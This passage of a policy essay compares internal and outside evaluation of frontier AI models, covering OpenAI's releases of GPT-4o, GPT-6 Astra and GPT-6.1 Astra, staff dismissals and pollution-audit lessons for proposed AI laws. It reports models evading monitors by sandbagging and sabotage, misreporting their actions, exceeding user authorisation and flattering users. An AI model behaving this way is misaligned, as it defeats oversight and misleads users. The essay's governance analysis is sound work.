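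### What employees have that visitors lack

Employees can see far more of a model than any external evaluator. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Employees also have access during training and early internal use, so they can catch a problem before an external evaluator's access begins.

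Internal safety teams also have a formal place in the release decision. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI compiles a report on what the model can do for its Safety Advisory Group, along with a second report that describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

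The framework gives outside tests a weaker position. OpenAI arranges them if it decides that a launch deserves deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, but doesn't have to.

This procedure covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, OpenAI had no reliable way to stop a model that was bad for its users but fell below that threshold.

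### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update passed the company's checks.

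The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some of the experienced model designers who talked to it said it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

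OpenAI considered holding back the update based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, but did not say who had made it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thought the problem came from a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval therefore probably misled the company twice, by making the model more sycophantic in training and then making it look good in the trial.

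Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule its testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and can be very hard to diagnose. If a vague feeling were enough to stop a launch, OpenAI might release very little. The testers had noticed a real problem, but they had no measurement to support it, and no rule required OpenAI to act on their judgement.

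OpenAI then promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The testers' warning was not enough to produce these changes, which OpenAI announced only after the update had failed in public.

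### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's staff had a written threshold to apply to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, from expert assessments and the previous few days' internal tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

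The government apparently did not order this, since a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was not following its main competitor either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August pause, which OpenAI linked to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack, as the first time safety concerns had led the company to halt parts of its development.

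Further tests settled Astra's level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also wrote a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened the page in a well-protected browser.

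On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access later to people defending computer systems. Everyone else got a version that refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost, warning customers that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

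OpenAI has not said who made the final decision or what the advisory group recommended. The company's staff clearly supplied much of the evidence. The UK institute's tests appeared in the system card, but OpenAI did not cite them as a reason for the restrictions.

OpenAI applied its own rule loosely. The 2025 framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could reply that it had not yet confirmed the model's level, and that the stronger safeguards were in place by the time it did. The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety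 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The written threshold gave the staff's findings force, but OpenAI could interpret and rewrite the rule it had to obey.

OpenAI released Astra despite an internal finding, acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI decided to release it partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol when nobody had told it to evade monitoring. The company deserves credit for publishing the result, but its framework set no threshold for how easy a model must be to monitor, so the finding had no automatic consequence.

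OpenAI also began to require Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them as coding agents, and it restricted that use at first. This changed its procedure for internal releases, and the change will have lasted if OpenAI applies the same requirement to later model families.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

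OpenAI's own researchers had flagged this behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but did not meet the standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what it had done. These results may be connected, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to exceed its authority. Jain spoke publicly for the decision to cancel the debut, but OpenAI did not say whether Jain, the advisory group or the company's leaders had made it.

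The best evidence that insiders can stop a release is that OpenAI cancelled a planned launch because of how a model behaved in tests, before the model had done any reported damage to customers. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. If the company was still following that rule 17 months later, the rule meets the standard for a lasting change, although OpenAI has not linked the decision to the promise.

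Given the timing, other pressures may also have contributed to stopping the launch. Eight days earlier, a research model had gained internet access, and OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. Altman had also recently backed calls for slower development. Without these events, the same test results might not have stopped the launch.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI corrected the fault. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify. By early December, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

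### The Preparedness team

OpenAI had meanwhile reorganised the people who assess its models for catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this to the technology site TNW. The disagreement is largely about the word "disbanded". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that neither side disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said the leaders for these areas all report to Jain.

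Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A reasonable argument for this is that colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, and that the team's members may not know the models as well as the engineers do. A cybersecurity specialist who works beside those engineers can notice a problem sooner and help them fix it.

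The danger is that nobody below Jain sees all the risks together. The Hugging Face attack involved a training method that rewarded cheating, a badly isolated test and agents that cooperated. A specialist in any one of these could have missed how they combined. Specialists inside a product team may also find it harder to object to a launch their manager wants. A separate team is easier to hold responsible because employees and regulators know whose job it was to object.

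OpenAI's later decisions suggest that the new structure can still restrain a launch. The company slowed Astra about a week after the reported break-up and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The decision to slow Astra is weak evidence, because the old team may have prepared much of the assessment. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is stronger evidence because it came two months after the change.

Frequent leadership changes have also weakened the continuity that insiders are supposed to provide. OpenAI reassigned its head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI systems. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor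 as head of safety, left OpenAI that July. METR has studied OpenAI's models for longer than any of these people led the Preparedness team.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and, according to some accounts, was also involved in the investigation.

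Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had done wrong, and that talking to METR was his job. In his post, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

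Balesni said OpenAI had told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied it. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

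On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with outside safety specialists.

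OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not publish the details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

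The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting unreleased models and private correspondence, and it may have evidence about named people that it can't fairly publish. But the three say they never received a full explanation, and all had recently voiced alarm in public about AI or OpenAI. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce its rules more strictly against critics who did break them.

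The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though on a narrower subject than METR had proposed.

Whoever is right, employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong are safer telling outsiders less. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi considered such rules a key early test of the company's good faith. OpenAI's later list of employees who may speak to Apollo makes the rules clearer for the people on it but discourages everyone else.

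The dismissals also show a weakness in the argument for relying on insiders. Employees have much better access than visiting evaluators, but the developer can end that access just as easily by firing them, and they also lose their salary.

### How insiders and outsiders depend on each other

An outside evaluator needs people inside the company who can explain which records exist and which questions are worth asking. The engagements described earlier are fairly good evidence of this. The Hugging Face investigators depended on OpenAI's records and staff, and METR's acceleration study relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers. The Hugging Face team used random sampling to check its data, which reduces this dependence, but OpenAI still had to hand over the messages first. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, argued after the dismissals that embedded evaluation only works if both executives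 and evaluators trust the safety researchers.

Insiders' warnings may be taken more seriously when an outside evaluator agrees with them. A manager can treat an employee's warning as one opinion in an internal argument, but cannot so easily ignore the same conclusion in a report that the board, the press or a regulator may read. The gpt-oss review may have had a similar effect, since METR's advice also reached the Safety Advisory Group. Korbak, Balesni and Wang evidently saw some value in outside scrutiny, since they argued that OpenAI could not ensure safety on its own, even though they had far more access than any outside evaluator. Their letter is evidence of what three insiders believed, and they may also have hoped that METR would support their side of an internal dispute.

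There is less evidence that external evaluators help internal safety staff influence release decisions. No public record describes executives who overruled their safety staff and then changed their minds because an outsider agreed with the staff. Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4 matched what Anthropic's own staff had seen but had no known effect on the launch date.

The GPT-4o update shows how internal testers and outside evaluators could have helped each other. If one of the uneasy testers had told an outside evaluator that the model seemed too eager to please, the evaluator might have measured how often it endorsed bad decisions and given OpenAI a figure to weigh against the favourable user trial. Without that tip, an evaluator testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably have missed the problem, because those tests don't measure flattery.

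### Why these cases cannot rank the two

OpenAI's internal tests preceded larger changes to releases than any outsider's findings did, but this does not make employees better evaluators. Employees test every model, usually before anyone else, so they will often find a serious problem first. An outsider who finds the same problem two weeks later may get no credit, even if their work was just as good. Internal and external evaluation can also overlap. OpenAI's August judgement on Astra drew on "expert assessments", and the company did not say whether all the experts were employees.

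The known cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI had good reason to publicise the restraint it showed with Astra, and it discussed the GPT-4o mistake after users had already seen the result. Nobody outside the company knows how often its staff have advised against a launch and been overruled. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had rejected or failed to carry out any recommendation from the board's safety committee, and when the committee had learned of that summer's breaches.

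A fairer comparison would record, across many releases, what employees and outsiders each found, when they reported it and what the company's leaders did next. OpenAI should already have part of this record, because it has committed in its framework to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. The framework gives employees, but not outside evaluators, the right to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

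## What audits in other industries show, and what the new AI rules require

Even a full record of findings and responses would be incomplete evidence, because developers choose which models outsiders test and who tests them. Nobody has randomly assigned outside evaluators to half of a large group of similar AI releases and compared the results. Researchers have run such experiments in other industries, where there are hundreds of factories or workplaces to compare. The experiment closest to the situation in AI involved auditors hired and paid by the companies they audited.

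### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the more heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

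*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the court that created the system had tried to keep auditors honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

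These rules did not work well. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories in the study that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the necessary measurements at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

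Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chance put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
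- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

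| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% of the factories were above it. The auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to pass and high enough to look believable. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

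Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported higher, more accurate pollution readings at factories under the new rules, where they did not depend on the factory for their next job. The improvement therefore did not require finding more honest auditors, which is relevant to AI evaluation because critics often focus on who the evaluators are and whom they know.

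### What the factories did

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, but the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

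The dirtiest factories made almost all of these reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Factories just over the limit had little reason to clean up because the regulator rarely punished them severely. It ordered a closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to severe punishment.

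The experiment tested the four parts together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own. There was also tentative evidence that the rechecks helped, since auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately even at factories under the old rules.

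Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks of the readings, a factory can secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. If factories can still choose their auditors, one known for leniency will attract business even with some rechecks. They also warn that two years may be too short to see how people would adapt. For example, the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

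### The parts that lasted

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but also needed the approval of Gujarat's High Court. Random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie helped to fund the experiment.) Four years later, the colleges were still not rechecking auditors' measurements on site. Instead, officials at the regulator scrutinised the reports themselves.

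Random assignment and fixed fees were lasting changes in procedure by the standard used for the AI cases. But Gujarat left out the rechecks, which were meant to catch dishonest auditors. Officials did not explain why, though 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. 3ie reports no later measurement of whether audits stayed accurate without rechecks.

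Hardik Shah, a senior administrator at the regulator and one of the study's lead researchers, helped the reform survive by continuing to support it through several changes of leadership. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked into similar systems but adopted neither the assignments nor the fees, despite the good evidence for Gujarat's approach and repeated praise for it from Indian government bodies. They had no outside auditors to reform, and changing their inspection rules could have led to legal challenges.

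### Random inspections of workplaces

A study of workplace safety inspections in the United States tests more directly whether a short visit can have lasting effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that were randomly chosen for inspection by regulators with 409 similar workplaces that were not. Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

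The inspections were random, but the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the original draw and not selected. They had to build the comparison group themselves, so the study was not quite an experiment, and a US Department of Labor review rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the records of the draw. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p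 = 0.07). If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

That figure probably understates the effect of an actual inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces the lottery had chosen and, within the next three years, also visited 24% of those it had not. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The longer period explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

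These studies suggest that a short inspection can have an effect that lasts for years, which is evidence that fixed-term AI evaluations do not fail simply because they are short. However, the inspectors worked for a regulator that could enforce safety rules, whereas METR and Apollo cannot penalise a developer. An employer also keeps using a dangerous machine it fixed after an inspection, while an AI developer may replace its model within months.

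Johnson and colleagues also found that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. For AI, this would mean evaluators spending more of their time on large jumps in capability or new safeguards, and less on minor updates.

### Does it help to change auditors?

A new evaluator is less likely to have grown close to the developer, but also knows less about its systems. Accountants have argued about the same trade-off for decades. Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied it in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), using data from China, where the partner who leads a company's audit must step aside after a set number of years. They counted audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts.

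Adjustments were more common in the departing partner's last year, which suggests that people work more carefully when they know a successor will soon look at the same accounts. They were also more common in the new partner's first year, which suggests that a fresh reviewer notices things the previous one missed or accepted. A fixed term may therefore improve an evaluation if another evaluator follows and can examine the earlier work.

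Most AI engagements, including METR's usual ones, end without anyone else taking over the evaluator's data and checking its conclusions. When Chinese audit partners rotated off, they also had colleagues who stayed on, because the rule required a new partner in charge but not a new audit firm. An AI developer that changed evaluators completely every few weeks would lose this continuity.

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' assignments did not prevent false reports, since the factory also chose the next auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for complicated work such as financial auditing, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The same probably applies to an evaluator who has to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Overlapping terms would give the next team time to learn from the current one, and each team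 would expect someone else to check its work.

### The Gender Shades follow-up

One well-known audit compared AI products whose makers were publicly criticized with products whose makers were not. In 2018, the Gender Shades study tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies the results before publishing them.

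Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. All three companies named in the first study had released new versions within seven months of that audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.4%, and Kairos's was 22.5%.

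This pattern fits the idea that public criticism led to the improvements, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so the follow-up cannot show whether they had also improved or how far behind they had started. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so they could have improved on similar photographs without improving as much in ordinary use. The same risk arises when a developer fixes the exact weakness an evaluator found.

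IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020. That same month, Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition product to police for a year, and it later extended the ban. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw features that inferred gender, age and emotion. These decisions went well beyond improving accuracy, but they followed years of criticism from many people and, in 2020, large protests against police violence in the United States, so the audits were probably one influence among several.

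Gender Shades had two advantages over most tests of frontier models. The researchers tested products already on the market, so they did not need a developer's permission to publish. They could also repeat the measurement later to show whether a fix had worked. Apollo made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4, but needed Anthropic's permission.

### What carries over to AI

Some lessons from Gujarat apply fairly directly. An auditor who needs the client's goodwill has an incentive to be lenient, and random assignment weakens that incentive. A second tester can discourage careless or slanted work by repeating some of the first tester's measurements. A truthful report has more effect when people know in advance what consequences they will face for a bad result.

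The payment rules carry over to AI less well, because evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for money. METR already refuses fees, so paying it from a central fund would change little. The developer would still decide whether to give it access to the next model. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would need to guarantee evaluators access as well as payment.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI because very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The Gujarat study, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Some AI evaluators also specialise in only one kind of risk, so a regulator choosing at random among three evaluators might assign a biology specialist to test for scheming.

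The biggest difference is in what auditors measure. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams that sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar readings. The risk that a model will help cause a catastrophe has no comparable unit. A second evaluator could repeat METR's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and confirm all three of its conflicting time horizons, but this would not settle which one the developer should use.

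Some parts of an AI evaluation are still easy to recheck. A second team can run the same jailbreaks, count how often a model attacks software outside its task, or read a sample of the transcripts behind a conclusion. The developer would have to keep the tested checkpoint available, and the first evaluator would have to share its test software. These checks would catch broken tests and invented results but would be less useful for judging whether a safety argument is sound.

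There is also no public evidence that AI evaluators make up results as Gujarat's auditors did. The known problem is closer to omission. METR has admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of its study of four companies. Rechecking test scores would not reveal such an omission, but an independent reader of the full private report might notice it.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks, in addition to testing them internally. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early and could not find one.

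The developer therefore still selects the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. The code's norm of 20 business days improves evaluators' working conditions. The EU's AI Act backs the code and applies to developers whether or not they sign it. The European Commission's power to fine developers under the Act's rules for general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. But the fines are for breaking the law, and an evaluator's bad finding does not automatically stop a release.

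### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill comes from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

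*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that is critical of the bill, describes its different rules for developers of different sizes. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of their models and their deployment decisions. An independent auditor would check every year whether they followed it.

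"Very large" developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess continuously whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The assessment would also cover models used only inside the company. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years.

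The annual auditor and the verification organisation would do different jobs. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, promises in its framework to run ten tests before every launch. The auditor would check whether Larkfield ran all ten. The verification organisation would judge whether those ten tests were enough, and could conclude that Larkfield had kept its promise and was still taking too much risk. None of OpenAI's four pilots does the auditor's job, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to the verification organisation's.

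The table compares the main rules with those in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The factory, from certified firms | Researchers, at random | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Probably the developer, which retains the organisation |
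| How often | Three visits a year | Three visits a year | Yearly audit of compliance, with continuous assessment of the framework |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, which can withdraw certification | Colleges repeat 20% of measurements | The Department of Commerce, which can revoke a licence |
| What follows a bad finding | Possible fine or closure, mostly for extreme pollution | The same | Emergency restrictions if a catastrophe is imminent |

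The bill's rules on selection and oversight look more like the system that failed in Gujarat than the one that replaced it. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification and could lose it for inaccurate reports, but they still wrote the reports factories wanted. If Larkfield could choose among three licensed organisations, it would have an obvious reason to prefer the one with the mildest reputation, which would give the other two a reason to become milder.

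The bill does have protections that Gujarat lacked. It includes rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine the market for assessors every year, including their independence. This review could show whether assessors were generally becoming more lenient, but it would be less effective than repeating a sample of individual assessments because it would not necessarily find which reports were wrong.

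### Setting a standard without a meter

The bill's standard is "adequate mitigation" of catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verifiers, argues that Congress should not write a single testing method into law because the technology changes too quickly. Competing organisations could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice.

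Fathom is right that fixed tests become outdated. If a law had required the tests of 2024, evaluators would now be checking for abilities that every leading model has. But Fathom's proposal depends on the government recognising poor work. In Gujarat, a college could discover a false reading within days. If a verifier wrongly judges a developer's safeguards adequate, the clearest proof may be the disaster that those safeguards should have prevented. The government would need an earlier check on quality, such as having a second verifier examine a random sample of assessments.

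Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent. Experience in Gujarat supports this. Factories only slightly above the limit made no measurable improvement, because the regulator kept its severe penalties for extreme cases. A developer with moderately weak safeguards might have just as little to fear from an honest assessment under the bill's emergency powers.

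Smaller penalties could fill this gap. A regulator could require a developer to publish the finding, repeat the assessment after a fix, or delay wider access until the verifier confirms the fix.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that one of OpenAI's top executives endorsed compulsory outside reviews. The company's wish for a single national regime may explain its support as much as the audits do. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already favoured outside auditing, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

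Congressman Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits are not enough, Amuse on X reports. Under such a system, developers could no longer choose their examiner. But the work would be concentrated in an agency that would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a change of government could alter how strict the agency was.

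Amuse on X worries more about a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations qualify and each assessment takes months, newer companies may run out of money while they wait. The concern is reasonable because few people now do this work, although the strictest requirements would apply only to companies that had already spent $10 billion. A shortage could also weaken the assessments, because the government would hesitate to revoke an assessor's licence if nobody else could take over.

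On 17 September 2026, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December. Eleven other bills from the same package had passed a different committee, but none had reached the full House.

The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor. Developers would then have one set of duties, but outside findings would keep the legal weight they have in California only if the federal penalties were at least as strong as that state's.

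Until Congress acts, American developers largely decide these matters themselves. Even after the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI chose the assessors for its own pilots, just as Anthropic chose METR. Neither company's arrangement includes the random assignment or independent rechecks that made Gujarat's auditors report more truthfully.
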